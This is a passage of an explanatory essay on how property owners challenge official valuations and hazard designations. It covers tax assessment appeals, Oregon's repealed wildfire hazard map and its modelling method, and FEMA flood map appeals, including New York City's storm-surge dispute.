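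### Does the official figure deserve the benefit of the doubt?

The court said the presumption was justified because officials follow rules that have "passed public scrutiny". It rejected Johnston's alternative of valuing houses by their sale prices because that could make valuations less uniform.

It is usually safe to assume that officials follow the rules. Field appraisers had inspected Johnston's house, and the assessor had thirty years of experience in the office. But an honest official can follow every rule and still choose the wrong quality grade, because the grade is a matter of judgement. If the final $674,465 is right, the March valuation was $58,196 too high and the middle of the realtor's range was $59,865 too low. Although these errors were almost equal, the March valuation would have stood if Johnston had not appealed, while the board did not consider the realtor's estimate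 credible evidence.

Johnston made a related argument that an assessor who changes the value only after an appeal should lose the presumption. The court disagreed because no rule barred the assessor from reviewing the value again and Johnston had not identified any error in the adjustment. The court's position also makes practical sense, because if assessors lost the presumption by correcting mistakes, they would have a reason to leave them uncorrected.

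The argument from public scrutiny is weaker. The Wyoming rule that went through this process requires assessors to use the state's software. It does not set the quality grade of a particular house or the sales ratio for its neighbourhood, and those can change the value by tens of thousands of dollars. Although public approval is a good reason to let assessors use a method, it is weak evidence that they have entered the right grade.

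Uniformity is a strong argument against Johnston's first request. If purchase prices determined taxable values, Johnston would pay tax on $365,000 while a neighbour who bought an identical house in 2022 might pay on nearly twice as much. The argument is weaker against the realtor's report, which was meant to estimate current market value, as the assessor's software does.

The assessor's practice of looking more closely at a house after an appeal is also hard to reconcile with uniformity. If other houses in the neighbourhood had the same inflated grade, their owners would keep paying too much tax unless they also appealed or the office regraded their houses. Uniform treatment would mean checking the neighbours' grades as well, but the opinion does not mention any regrading.

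### What an owner can realistically prove

Owners usually know their houses better than the assessor does, including details like a damp basement or an unfinished attic, so it is reasonable to expect them to point out input errors. But in Johnston's case, it was the assessor who found the two input errors, the grade and the siding, after the appeal prompted a check. Bloomberg Tax's *Nebraska Tax Commission Reverses Douglas County’s Property Value Decisions* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a company appealed the values of six properties. The county's appraiser then proposed new figures based on changed condition ratings and corrected paperwork, and the company accepted them.

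Model errors are harder to prove because the assessor holds most of the evidence. Wyoming requires the two sides to exchange documents before a hearing, and Johnston received the list of sales. But to test the neighbourhood ratio, Johnston would also have needed the depreciated cost of each house sold, a list of the sales the assessor had excluded as outliers, and enough knowledge of statistics to interpret the result.

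Hiring an expert may cost more than the appeal is worth. At a tax rate of 1 per cent, cutting a valuation by $60,000 saves $600 a year. Even owners who win may not get their money back. Bloomberg Tax's *Minnesota Tax Court Reduces Valuation of Lake Superior Property* (2026) reported that Karl and Elizabeth Johansson persuaded the court to lower the county's valuations of their land by an average of $908,500 over four years. The court later let them recover filing fees and the cost of their expert's time testifying, but not the cost of preparing the appraisal, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Minnesota Tax Court Awards Partial Costs in Property Tax Case* (2026).

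Many places in New York assess homes at a fraction of their market value, and an official ratio determines the fair assessment. If the ratio is 10 per cent, a home worth $500,000 should be assessed at $50,000. If homes are really assessed at 8 per cent on average, the fair figure is $40,000. New York Appellate Digest (2026) reported that in February 2026 a New York appeal court held that homeowners may dispute the official ratio with their own ratio study in the state's small-claims procedure for assessments. The ruling makes this kind of challenge more accessible, but homeowners still have to produce the study, which is difficult without a lawyer.

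The official figure does not always stand when neither side has reliable evidence. In Indiana, an assessor raised the value of an apartment complex by 214 per cent in one year. The state's review board found both sides' evidence unreliable and returned the assessment to the previous year's value, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Indiana Tax Review Board Reduces Taxpayer’s 2024 Apartment Assessment* (2026). Returning to the earlier value protects owners from sudden increases, but an outdated value can be too low, and other taxpayers then pay a larger share of the tax.

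### Two rulings of February 2026

Two decisions show what kind of evidence can overcome the presumption. The first concerned 93 acres of vacant land in Cook County, Minnesota, with nearly 5,000 feet of frontage on two lakes. The county valued the land at $1.92 million for 2023. The owner, Rainier Property LLC, submitted an expert's appraisal.

The Minnesota Tax Court cut the value by about a third, to $1.3 million, because much of the frontage was unsuitable for development. Judge Beverly Luther Quast, who also presided over the Buhl 42 case, called the owner's appraisal "a more precise study" of the property than the county's mass appraisal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Tax Court Slashes Valuation of Vacant Lakefront Parcel* (2026). McCool (2026) reported in *Minn. Tax Court Lowers Tax Value Of Recreational Lot* that the court considered the mass appraisal unreliable.

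Unlike Johnston, Rainier identified a physical feature that made the land less valuable than its long shoreline suggested, and presented an expert appraisal that the court found credible. Once an owner has presented credible evidence, the county's evidence matters too. In an earlier Minnesota case, Walmart's appraiser valued a store at $7.9 million against the official $11.8 million. Hennepin County only critiqued that appraisal and offered no valuation of its own, and the court adopted Walmart's figure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Minnesota Tax Court Reduces Walmart Supercenter Property Tax Valuation* (2025).

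The second February decision concerned the whole 2023 assessment roll of Cuba, a town in western New York. Owners there have long disputed assessments at Cuba Lake, and the town won two court rulings on them in 2011. In July 2024, a group called the Cuba Lake Committee for Fair Assessments won a lower court ruling that the 2023 roll was void, but an appeal court reversed it, as the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance's *Judicial cases* records.

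The taxpayers argued that the town's method was arbitrary and unconstitutional. The appeal court held that they had not overcome the presumption of validity because they lacked substantial evidence of overvaluation based on sound theory and objective data. It also found that the firm hired by the town used a rational market-value method, according to Bloomberg Tax's *New York Supreme Court Upholds Town of Cuba Tax Assessment Validity* (2026). New York courts have long taken this position. In *Eanniello v. Morris* (Counsel Stack, 1996), the judges held that merely asserting that a method was arbitrary did not defeat the presumption.

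The Cuba taxpayers therefore needed evidence that the method had produced wrong values. A study might have provided it by showing that the town assessed lakeside houses at a higher percentage of their sale prices than other houses. Rainier asked only for a lower value on one parcel, but the Cuba taxpayers wanted the whole roll voided, which would have put every tax bill in the town in doubt, including those of owners who had no complaint.

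Johnston might have lost even with an appraisal as good as Rainier's, because Wyoming's Supreme Court, unlike the Minnesota Tax Court, does not choose the more accurate of two valuations.

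## Wildfire hazard maps that impose duties on single lots

An owner who disputes a tax valuation can compare it with the sale prices of similar properties, but there is no comparable check on the wildfire hazard of a single lot. A lot with a 1 in 250 chance of burning each year will probably not burn in the next fifty years, and that would not show the estimate was wrong. Owners who object to a wildfire class therefore have to challenge how the mapmakers assigned it.

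In Oregon that argument centred on scale mismatch, the use of a model built for whole landscapes to regulate a single tax lot (a parcel as the county assessor records it). The state published two maps that gave every lot a class. It withdrew the first after five weeks, and the legislature voted to repeal the second less than six months after its release.

### How simulated fires become a hazard class

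The 2025 map's technical guide is unusually open about its method. Dunn and McEvoy (2025), in *Mapping Wildfire Hazard and the Wildland-Urban Interface*, describe the work that they and others at Oregon State University did with Pyrologix, a fire-modelling company:

1. Pyrologix simulated at least 10,000 possible fire seasons and counted how many of them burned each cell of land. A cell that burned in 40 of 10,000 seasons has a burn probability of 0.004, or one fire every 250 years on average.
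2. A second program simulated fire in each cell under 216 combinations of wind speed, wind direction and fuel moisture, to estimate the length of the flames.
3. Pyrologix converted flame length into an intensity score between 0 and 100. The score also depends on the main fuel, because fires in grass, shrubs and timber differ in the damage they do and in how easily crews can put them out.
4. The researchers multiplied burn probability by intensity score to get a hazard value for each cell of 30 by 30 metres.
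5. They averaged the cells across each tax lot and compared the result with two thresholds. A value up to 0.001911 was low, a value above 0.137872 was high, and anything between was moderate.

If the imaginary house stood on an Oregon lot with a burn probability of 0.004 and expected flames of 4 to 6 feet, its hazard class would depend on which fuel the mapmakers had recorded.

| Main fuel on the map | Intensity score | Hazard value | Class |
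|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 30 | 0.12 | Moderate |
| Shrub | 40 | 0.16 | High |
| Timber | 50 | 0.20 | High |

If the data show shrub where there is really grass, the lot moves from moderate to high. (A different fuel would also change the flame length and the burn probability, which the table holds constant.)

Chance can also affect how a lot near a threshold is classified. With an intensity score of 40, a cell that burns in 34 of 10,000 simulated seasons has a hazard value of 0.136, which is moderate. At 35 seasons the value is 0.140, which is high. If the seasons are independent, a count of about 35 would vary by chance by roughly six either way from one run of the simulation to the next. Averaging over neighbouring cells doesn't reduce this variation much, because one large simulated fire burns many of them at once. The problem is confined to lots near the threshold, since a cell that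 burns in 200 seasons would be rated high in practically any run.

The thresholds were a policy choice. The researchers took the hazard values around 792,949 buildings and proposed lines at the 40th and 90th percentiles, which the state's Board of Forestry adopted in June 2022. "High" therefore meant roughly the top tenth, not a particular chance of losing a house. A line at the 85th percentile would have put about 40,000 more buildings in the high class. Ranking makes sense for deciding where to spend limited money first, but it is harder to justify to an owner whose lot scores 0.138 and who must follow rules that do not apply at 0.137.

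A lot in the high hazard class carried duties only if it also lay in the wildland-urban interface, the zone where buildings meet or mix with burnable vegetation. Outside the areas set aside for city growth, land counted as part of this zone only if it had at least one building per 40 acres. A circle of exactly 40 acres has a radius of 744.73 feet, so a lone building inside it just meets that minimum. The researchers wanted to leave isolated buildings out, so they made a sensible correction, widening the radius by about 15 inches to 746 feet, which put every lone building just below the minimum.

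### What the map could not see on one lot

Some of the inputs were much coarser than the 30-metre cells. Pyrologix first estimated burn probability on 120-metre cells, each covering about 3.6 acres, and summarised the weather for the flame simulations in 4-kilometre squares. The fire-season simulation divided the state into 14 regions and used daily records from one representative weather station in each.

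Many lots were also smaller than the cells. The software could not compute an average for 456,188 lots, nearly a quarter of the state's roughly 1.9 million tax lots (Rush, 2025, *Oregon Legislature repeals contested wildfire hazard map*), generally because the lot did not contain the centre of any cell. For these, the researchers used the value at the middle of the lot.

In response to complaints that neighbours with similar land had different classes, the researchers averaged the hazard values over a square of 20 by 20 cells, which covers about 89 acres. This further weakened the link between the map and the single lot. A half-acre lot fills little more than two of those 400 cells, so if its own hazard dropped to zero and its surroundings stayed the same, its final value would fall by only about 0.6 per cent.

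That is reasonable for a measure of hazard, but it means the duty on each lot depended on a class that describes the neighbourhood. *Policy and Implementation Insights from Oregon's SB 762/80 Wildfire Hazard Mapping Process* (Casey, 2025) quotes an interviewee in a University of Oregon study who recalled telling people that "this is not a property lot specific map, this is a landscape map". The legislature had created this conflict in its 2021 law, which required a map detailed enough to assess risk at the level of individual ownership, and the mapmakers supplied a value for every lot.

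### The first map, 2021–2022

In September 2020 a windstorm drove several very large fires across western Oregon. They destroyed over 4,000 homes and other structures. A bill proposing a state wildfire map had failed earlier that year, according to the Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Wildfire Policy Development 2013-2025* (2025). In 2021 the legislature passed Senate Bill 762, which put $220 million into wildfire programmes and ordered a map with five risk classes, from "no risk" to "extreme".

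A 26-member committee spent 66.5 hours working out the rules, but the last steps were rushed. According to Casey's timeline, Oregon State University received the fire data on June 3, 2022, the Board of Forestry adopted the rules on June 8, and the map went online on June 30. Senator Jeff Golden, who championed the law, told residents that lawmakers had chosen to move quickly and "correct as we go" (OPB, *Swamped by public outcry, Oregon withdraws controversial wildfire risk map*, 2022).

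The Oregon Department of Forestry wrote to owners of high-risk and extreme-risk lots, but its letters gave few details of the coming regulations. The owners responded with about 3,000 phone calls and 2,200 appeals. About 1,700 people attended public meetings, and the department moved one meeting online after threats of violence.

According to the Oregon Department of Forestry's *Appeals process suspended*, an owner or a local government could ask for a higher or lower class by showing that the assignment broke the board's rules, that the data contained an error, or that other pertinent facts justified a change. The department withdrew the map on August 4, and its statement, which Whole Community News published, made the appeals moot. The department kept them as evidence of which areas needed another look, so owners who had appealed over one lot in effect helped to review the model.

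### The second map, 2023–2025

Senate Bill 80, passed in 2023, reduced the map's five classes to three and renamed it a hazard map. It also gave owners the right to a contested case, a trial-like hearing before an administrative judge. A separate law barred insurers from using a state map to cancel or refuse to renew a homeowner's policy or to raise premiums.

The largest change concerned farmland. Under a rule the Board of Forestry approved in September 2024, the researchers adjusted any mapped field that satellite-based data showed as irrigated in at least one year from 2017 to 2021. They set its burn probability to 1 in 10,000 and its intensity score to 10. The product, 0.001, falls below the threshold for the low class. The change affected about 2.7 million acres, according to Oregon State University.

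County planners improved the adjustment before the map became final. Planners in Hood River County noticed unexplained gaps in the data for irrigated orchards, and planners in Baker County found that the data often missed wet hay meadows. The researchers checked both problems and corrected them statewide.

The department released the final map on January 7, 2025. The duties now applied to 6 per cent of tax lots, or about 114,000. Owners would have to keep defensible space, a zone around the house with little to burn. New houses would need fire-resistant features, as would existing ones after certain upgrades. The state had not yet finalised these standards. The law firm Schwabe's *Oregon Wildfire Hazard and Wildland-Urban Interface Map Appeals Due March 10, 2025* warned that owners had until March 10 to contest a lot's class without knowing exactly what it would require of them, and that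 those who missed the deadline would have to wait for the next revision in 2030.

On February 17, Governor Tina Kotek told the Oregon Department of Forestry to keep accepting appeals but to stop sending them to the hearings office until the legislative session ended. The aim was to let lawmakers debate the map without a parallel appeals process, according to the Oregon Governor's Office (*Governor Kotek Pauses Wildfire Hazard Map Appeals Referrals*). The department then told owners they could hold a place in the queue by filing the form and writing "further information will be provided" in the box for details (*ODF clarifies property owner requirements to appeal hazard zone and wildland-urban interface*). A week after the pause, Deschutes County's commissioners voted 2–1 to appeal on behalf of every property in the county with both designations (*County Commissioners vote 2-1 to appeal State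 wildfire hazard map designations*).

Harney and Grant counties instead sued the department on March 7, along with a property owners' association and a group of owners, according to Elkhorn Media Group's *Grant & Harney counties and others file lawsuit against ODF* (2025). They complained mainly about notice. Writing for the association in *Counties file critical lawsuit over wildfire map*, Bayer argued that the notices lacked the State Forester's signature and did not mention that sellers would have to disclose a wildland-urban interface designation. Owners whose lots were not both high-hazard and in the interface received no letter, only a map on a website.

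The complaint raises the question that separated the two old Denver tax cases, whether the state was making a general rule or deciding about individual owners. A website might be adequate notice of a general rule. But Oregon had promised a hearing for each lot, and the letters in the Oregon Department of Forestry's *Wildfire hazard map notification packet* proposed a hazard assignment for "property that you own". That makes the map look much more like a set of individual decisions. The counties' argument was strongest for owners who had to disclose a designation they might never have heard of.

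Before the court ruled, the state Senate voted unanimously for repeal in April, and the House voted for it 50 to 1 in June. Kotek signed Senate Bill 83. Nesteroff notes that it voided the orders that had assigned properties to hazard zones. This left nothing to decide in the pending appeals and gave the counties most of what they had asked the court for.

### Why clearing brush could not win an appeal

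Many owners objected that the map ignored the land they had cleared or the metal roof they had fitted. "All that doesn't matter", one told Casey after spending thousands of dollars. The 2025 appeal rules let an owner contest the wildland-urban interface designation, how the Oregon Department of Forestry had applied weather, climate, topography and vegetation, or whether it had followed the required process. Defensible space and fire-resistant materials did not count, and nobody would visit the property, according to the department's *Wildfire Hazard Map Contested Case Appeals FAQ*.

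The official reason was that the map measured hazard and not mitigated risk, which is the harm still expected after counting the owner's precautions. A metal roof affects only mitigated risk, because it makes a house less likely to ignite but doesn't change the fire coming towards it.

Brush is a harder case because vegetation is one of the four factors an owner could contest, but clearing it would hardly have changed the hazard value. The fuel data reflected conditions at the start of the 2022 fire season, so they left out later work, and averaging over 89 acres would have reduced the effect of any earlier clearing to almost nothing.

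There is also a good argument in principle for leaving such work out. If clearing brush moved a lot from high to moderate, the duty to keep the brush down would lapse, the brush could grow back, and the lot would return to the high class at the next update. A duty to maintain a lot should therefore depend on a condition that the maintenance does not change. An owner who had already done the work also had little more to do under the rules, at least for defensible space.

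But Oregon did not apply the distinction consistently. The state's summary of the 2024 draft, published by Whole Community News, called irrigation "a mitigating factor", although irrigation is something people do to land and can stop. One of Casey's interviewees pointed out that a farm's water might run out in August of a drought year, when fire danger is high. The fire simulations also accounted for some fuel-reduction work that federal and state agencies had recorded up to 2021. The map therefore reflected some work by farmers and public agencies but none by homeowners.

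Satellites can detect irrigated fields across a whole state, but no statewide record shows whose gutters are clean. This difference in available data is a sound reason to treat irrigation and home precautions differently, but it does not support telling a homeowner that precautions have no place in a hazard map.

Filing was free, and an individual did not need a lawyer, but the hearing would also have been difficult because the owner had to show a fault in the science or in the department's conduct to change a class, and few people can re-estimate a burn probability. After the hearing, the State Forester, who headed the department that had issued the map, would have signed the final order. The owner could then have appealed to the Oregon Court of Appeals.

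Oregon had tried an approach that did reward mitigation. Under a 1997 law, county fire staff updated hazard maps every five years and, after local inspection, adjusted the class of properties whose owners had done the work. Only three counties adopted the approach, which left most of the state without a map.

Casey suggests keeping the landscape class and adding a second map layer that records each owner's mitigation, perhaps from photographs sent through an app. This would answer the complaint without removing the duty. Somebody would have to check the photographs, though, and repeat the check, because brush can grow back the year after an owner clears it.

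### Was the map good enough?

Casey's study is the fullest account of why people objected. It draws on 35 interviews (24 with members of the public, six with county staff and local experts, and five with state officials), about 18 hours of meetings between the state and county officials, and a file of about 3,000 calls and appeals about the 2022 map. Besides the mismatch of scale, participants complained that the state was writing the rules while it was still making the map, and that it involved local experts too late. Most people who file appeals are unhappy, so the file can't be used to estimate how common these views were. The study also did not test whether the hazard classes were correct.

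Critics of the map included Senator Noah Robinson, who told Willamette Week that it was "riddled with errors" (*Lawmakers and Gov. Tina Kotek Try to Control Damage From Fire Maps*, 2025). The corrections to orchards and hay meadows show that the drafts did contain errors, some of them repeated over large areas, and that the researchers fixed errors when somebody brought them usable evidence. The corrections don't show how many of the 1.9 million lots still had the wrong class in January 2025.

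Oregon State University said its choices suited the agencies' needs and were based on peer-reviewed science and the rule-making committees' guidance. The simulation program has long been used in regional and national fire planning, and Pyrologix adjusted it to match the number and size of past fires. This is good evidence that the model predicts about the right total burned area, but weaker evidence that it predicts fires in the right places. Similarly, a tax office's good median assessment ratio is little evidence that it valued a particular house accurately.

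Later fires could test the map better. *Five things to know about Oregon's record wildfire season* (Rathore, 2026) reports that 2.5 million acres had burned in the state by late August 2026, a record, and that 1.8 million of them were mainly brush and grass. Anyone with the map's data could check whether land in the high-hazard class burned more often than the rest. The modellers could not have fitted the map to those fires, so a clear difference would be strong evidence for the map, though it would not show whether a single lot near the class boundary was classified correctly.

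The season doesn't show that repeal was a mistake, either. The building rules would mostly have affected new houses, and few are built in a year. Acres burned are also a poor guide to homes lost. In 2024, the previous record year, 1.9 million acres burned but relatively few structures did.

Representative Dacia Grayber, the legislature's only professional firefighter, cast the single House vote against repeal. *Oregon abandons wildfire risk maps* (Aton, 2025) quotes her as saying, "We have a tool here that we're walking away from". This defence holds even if the map is wrong about some lots. If the aim is to have new houses in dangerous areas built with better materials, a map that is right about areas will largely achieve that, and an owner just inside the hazard boundary who builds a more fire-resistant house than necessary still gets some benefit for the money.

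It works less well for an owner who isn't building anything, for whom the high class meant yearly clearing work and possibly a lower sale price. Many owners also blamed the map for their insurance problems, though this was probably the weakest of the common complaints. Insurers could not legally use the map. They relied on their own risk scores, which repeal did not change, and they happened to be raising premiums and cancelling policies when the first drafts of the map appeared.

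On balance, the critics were right about the mismatch, but that did not require Oregon to abandon the map. The state could have kept it for building codes and for deciding where to spend money, and let counties rather than individual owners contest it. Casey recommends a similar approach because a county can collect evidence about irrigation or fuel over an area large enough to change the result. But counties keep uneven records, so those with more staff would probably win more corrections.

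### After repeal, and in other states

Senate Bill 83 kept the building and defensible-space standards as models that local governments may adopt, according to the Oregon Department of Forestry's *Legislative Update* (2025). The same legislature found new permanent funding for mitigation, which the department put at about $43 million every two years. In *Advancing Fire Protection in Oregon* (2025), a draft report to the governor and legislature, the Wildfire Programs Advisory Council asked for time to see whether local adoption works.

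*Oregon Trails California on Wildfire-Safe Building Rules After Repealing Its Statewide Map* (McNamara, 2026) reports that Oregon currently has no statewide wildfire protections for new construction like California's. An insurance-industry research institute compared 13 Western states and gave California 87 points out of 110, Utah 67, Colorado 61 and Oregon 50. Only the first three have statewide frameworks for both fire-resistant construction and defensible space, according to *Report IDs Gaps in Wildfire-Resistant Construction Requirements Across Western States* (Insurance Journal, 2026). The institute scored states' rules, training and assistance for owners, so a high score does not mean that a state's map is accurate.

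California's experience suggests that scale mismatch alone does not make a map fail. The state issued its first fire hazard map in 1985, last revised it in March 2025, and also regulates wildfire by parcel. One plausible difference is that Californians have had four decades to get used to the zones, whereas Oregonians learned of their hazard class, the deadline for contesting it and the still-unfinished rules from a single mailing.

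Washington is building a map under a 2024 law, with four levels from low to very high. Once the map is complete, every county, city and town that issues building permits in high or very high areas must apply parts of a model wildfire code. The county-level maps will start from a base assessment that leaves out defensible space and fuel reduction. Oregon also separated hazard from mitigation, which angered owners there.

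Unlike in Oregon, local governments will be able to update their maps from local assessments, with the approval of the jurisdiction's fire marshal. A marshal who visits a hillside and finds that the mapped "shrub" is mown grass can change the map for the whole hillside at once. Unlike under Oregon's 1997 scheme, the building duty does not depend on whether a county chooses to take part. But a marshal who answers to local politicians will face pressure to lower hazard classes that residents dislike, even when those classes are correct.

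## Technical appeals against flood maps

A single lot's flood zone is easier to check than its wildfire class, because the edge of a flood zone depends on elevation. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) estimates how high the water would rise in a severe flood, and a surveyor can measure whether the ground is above that level. An owner or town can contest a proposed map only through a technical appeal, which must show that the map is scientifically or technically incorrect. Hardship and local opposition are not grounds for appeal, and neither is a property's flood history on its own. The City of Key West, in *Appealing New Flood Maps*, tells residents that FEMA will not accept statements such as "My home has never flooded".

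### From storm to flood zone

For a river, engineers estimate how much water a rare rainstorm would send downstream (hydrology) and how high the water would rise at each point along the channel (hydraulics). They then compare the water level with the height of the ground. On the coast, they simulate storms that push seawater ashore, add the waves, and work out how far inland the water and waves would reach. For its current study of the New York and New Jersey coast, FEMA (2022) also sent crews to record dunes, vegetation, flood defences and new buildings.

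Both methods produce a base flood elevation, the level that water has a 1 per cent chance of reaching in any year. A hypothetical coast with three kinds of storm illustrates how this level is calculated.

| Kind of storm | Chance in any year | Water level |
|---|---|---|
| Severe hurricane | 0.4% | 13 feet |
| Strong winter storm | 0.6% | 11 feet |
| Moderate winter storm | 3% | 8 feet |

Water reaches 11 feet only in the hurricane and the strong winter storm. Their chances add up to 1 per cent, so the base flood elevation is 11 feet. If the model overstates the water level in the strong winter storm by a foot, the correct elevation is 10 feet, even though the hurricane estimate was right. On flat ground a foot of water can cover many streets, so an error about one kind of storm can put many houses in the wrong zone.

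The Special Flood Hazard Area is the land that the 1 per cent flood would cover. Its zones have names beginning with A or V. According to FEMA's *Coastal Flood Hazards*, V zones are coastal areas with computed waves of 3 feet or more, and they have stricter building requirements. Most low-risk and moderate-risk land is labelled X.

Owners in a mapped flood zone who have federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance, and new building there must follow local floodplain rules. These are now the main effects of the zone boundary, because FEMA began pricing policies by other means in October 2021. New maps in 2026 put thousands more homes in the zone, across more than 100 communities in 12 states. Their owners had 45 days to get insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *FEMA's New Flood Maps Means More Homes Require Flood Insurance* (2026).

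A property with a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year has about a 26 per cent chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Legal duties change at the flood zone boundary even though the risk is nearly the same on both sides.

### The 90-day appeal

The federal regulations, which the government publishes online in eCFR's *Appeals from Proposed Flood Elevation Determinations*, set out the procedure:

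1. FEMA publishes the proposed flood levels in the Federal Register and twice in a local newspaper. The second newspaper notice starts a period of 90 days.
2. Owners and tenants who believe the proposal harms their property rights send their appeals to the community's chief executive, such as the mayor.
3. The chief executive combines the appeals and decides whether the evidence justifies one in the community's own name. If the community does not appeal, FEMA still reviews the individual appeals.
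4. FEMA resolves the appeal by consulting local officials, holding a hearing, or sending the conflicting data to an independent scientific body or another federal agency.
5. FEMA issues a final determination, and the map takes effect within six months.
6. An appellant who still disagrees has 60 days to go to a federal district court. The new levels apply in the meantime unless the court suspends them.

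The evidence required depends on the alleged error. An appellant who alleges a measurement mistake or a change in the land must identify the source of the error and supply new data certified by an engineer or surveyor. An appellant who accepts FEMA's method but says the agency misapplied it or used poor data must run the same method again and itemise each change. An appellant who rejects the method must supply an alternative analysis and explain why it is more correct.

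Under the regulation, scientific correctness is "often a matter of degree", so an appellant must produce a better estimate rather than only point out a flaw. Indiana similarly requires an owner to establish an alternative value for a house, but in a flood map appeal the alternative may be a computer model of a river.

In 2012 Congress added a second ground of appeal, that FEMA had wrongly designated a flood zone, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. As of June 2026, the regulation still mentions only flood levels.

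The independent body is usually a Scientific Resolution Panel of experts in hydrology and hydraulics. According to PolicyRisk's *More FEMA Flood Maps*, the panel becomes available if FEMA and the community cannot agree after at least 60 days of consultation. The panel matters because its experts can examine the conflicting data directly, whereas district judges apply the lenient arbitrary and capricious test, so a town with the better flood model could still lose in court.

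A panel case can take years. In Morris County, New Jersey, the appeal period ran from February to May 2018, the panel decided the case in June 2020, and FEMA issued revised preliminary maps in September 2023, according to FEMA's *Morris County, NJ CCO Meeting* (2026). The maps for the three towns involved, Lincoln Park, Montville and Pequannock, took effect on August 19, 2025, more than seven years after the appeal period closed. About five of those years passed after the panel's decision. According to Morris County's *Map Adoption Process*, adopting a map normally takes 18 to 24 months.

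### Letters for one building

An owner who thinks the map is wrong about one house normally asks FEMA for a letter that amends the map without redrawing it, instead of filing an appeal. The City of Fort Collins, Colorado, explains that the appeal period is for disputes about larger areas because FEMA's maps are usually too coarse to show a change to a single lot.

Suppose the imaginary timber house stood beside a creek where the mapped flood level is 5,400.0 feet above sea level, and the map showed the house inside the flood zone. A surveyor measures the lowest ground touching the walls, known as the lowest adjacent grade, at 5,400.5 feet. That is half a foot above the flood level, so the owner can apply for a Letter of Map Amendment. FEMA's letters list both heights in the same table, as in its determination for the Skye Ranch subdivision. If the bottom of the garden is at 5,398 feet, FEMA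 can remove the house from the zone and leave part of the lot in it.

A Letter of Map Amendment is for property on naturally high ground, according to the State of Tennessee's *Letters of Map Changes*. If a builder raised the site with soil, the owner needs a Letter of Map Revision Based on Fill. Fall River County, South Dakota, calls the first case an "inadvertent inclusion" because the map was too coarse to show the small patch of high ground. Either letter ends the federal requirement to carry flood insurance on the house, though a lender may still insist on a policy.

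The survey corrects an input error but takes FEMA's flood level as given. A half-foot margin therefore offers little reassurance, because the model that produced the level could be wrong by more than that. If the model put the level a foot too high, the true figure would be 5,399.0 feet. A neighbour whose ground is at 5,399.5 feet would then belong outside the zone but could not get an amendment, because the survey would show it below the official level. If the model put the level a foot too low, the owner of the timber house would get a letter for a building that belongs in the zone.

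A third kind of letter, the Letter of Map Revision, changes the map for a wider area. FEMA issues it after a physical change to the land or waterway, such as a new levee, or after an updated analysis. InMaricopa reported that one such letter in Maricopa, Arizona, removed 528 parcels from the floodplain and added more than 100 others. The mayor partly credited flood-prevention work upstream. Unlike a survey of one house, a new model of the whole floodplain can add neighbouring properties to the zone, because it may show that the water goes somewhere new.

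### New York City's appeal

The best-known technical appeal concerns storm surge in New York City. FEMA had not significantly updated the city's flood maps since 1983, although the official version dates from 2007. It issued preliminary maps in December 2013, just over a year after Hurricane Sandy, and revised them in January 2015. The revised maps put 35,000 more homes and buildings in the highest-risk areas.

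The city filed its appeal in June 2015, partly to challenge FEMA's estimate of a 1950 storm. With that estimate in the model, the 1 per cent flood at Battery Park, at the southern tip of Manhattan, reached 11.6 feet, 1.4 feet above the city's own calculation, according to E&E News' *New York City, a climate change leader, challenges enlarged flood maps*. The table of invented storms shows why one kind of storm can matter so much. A past storm also suits a technical dispute because modellers can compare a simulation with water levels recorded at the time.

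Daniel Zarrilli, who ran the city's recovery and resiliency office, told E&E News that the floodplain had expanded since 1983, but by less than FEMA's maps showed.

In its comments on the preliminary maps, the environmental group NRDC complained that they understated the risk by leaving out recent sea level rise and data from Sandy. It pointed to an area near the Rockaway Beach Boardwalk in Queens that Sandy had flooded but that FEMA had placed in zone X, where the modelled chance of flooding is below 0.2 per cent a year. Flooding in such a place is a good reason to check the model, although one flood does not prove a map wrong, since a storm can exceed the 1 per cent flood level anywhere.

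In October 2016, FEMA and New York City announced a settlement in which FEMA agreed to revise the maps using the city's data and analyses, and to pay for the work (FEMA 2016). The City of New York's *Flood Maps* says FEMA "agreed with the City's findings", but the joint announcement did not adopt 10.2 feet or any other level. Because the parties settled, no independent panel decided whose model was better.

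Until new maps were ready, the 2007 maps would govern insurance, saving coastal households tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the announcement. The building code would use the stricter preliminary maps of 2015, even though the city had just called them wrong. This made sense because a new building will stand for decades as the sea rises, while an insurance policy covers only the current year's risk. The arrangement was also politically convenient, because the cost fell on future builders rather than existing owners.

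The replacement study has been slow. The City of New York had expected the preliminary maps to become official in 2016 or 2017. In a 2022 newsletter, FEMA aimed to finish the storm-surge analysis by that summer and set out a timeline running to 2026. In July 2023, FEMA's *Overland Field Reconnaissance* (2023) announced that the surge work was complete and the study of waves over land was starting. In June 2026, eleven years after the appeal, the city's website still described the maps as under revision.

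The website also still said that the 2007 maps set insurance rates, but FEMA no longer prices policies by zone. The old maps still determine who must buy a policy. Owners of most of the 35,000 additional buildings have therefore presumably not had to buy one for a decade, including owners of any buildings that belong in the zone according to the city's own figures.

The new study may not give the city the lower levels it wanted. FEMA has adopted new methods for transitional storms, which are tropical cyclones that change character as they meet other weather systems, as Sandy did. According to FEMA's newsletter, conventional models often simulate lower surges for these storms than the historical record shows. Correcting this would raise the estimates for transitional storms, while the city objected to an estimate it considered too high. The final level at Battery Park depends on both this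 correction and the estimate the city disputed.

The delay also keeps outdated maps in use. Researchers at the New School, a university in New York, tracked construction and population in six flood-prone neighbourhoods from 2007 to 2018. They warned that the old maps might leave tens of thousands more residents exposed and unable to pay for damage, Jeffrey-Wilensky reported in *NYC's outdated flood maps leave thousands at risk for disaster bills*.

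### Who gets the map changed

New York's appeal sought lower flood levels, and revisions to preliminary maps nationally also tended to take buildings out of the high-risk zone. In *To Appeal and Amend*, Lea and Pralle (2021) compared preliminary flood maps with the versions later in force, for places with recently updated maps. They overlaid digital building outlines on both versions and counted how many buildings had moved into or out of the high-risk zone. On net, more than 20,000 buildings had moved out.

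Changes were more frequent in counties and census tracts (small areas used for census statistics) where homes were more expensive, buildings were newer and a larger share of residents were white.

A net figure does not show how many buildings were added to the flood zone and how many were removed, and the study measured changes to maps, so it could not count failed appeals. It also does not show that the removals were mistaken. If FEMA's preliminary maps tend to overstate flood levels, a fair process would mostly remove buildings. Owners of newer buildings may also have stronger cases, because those buildings may have better survey records or stand on ground that a developer raised. But wealth probably explains part of the pattern, because engineering evidence costs money whether or not the claim is valid.

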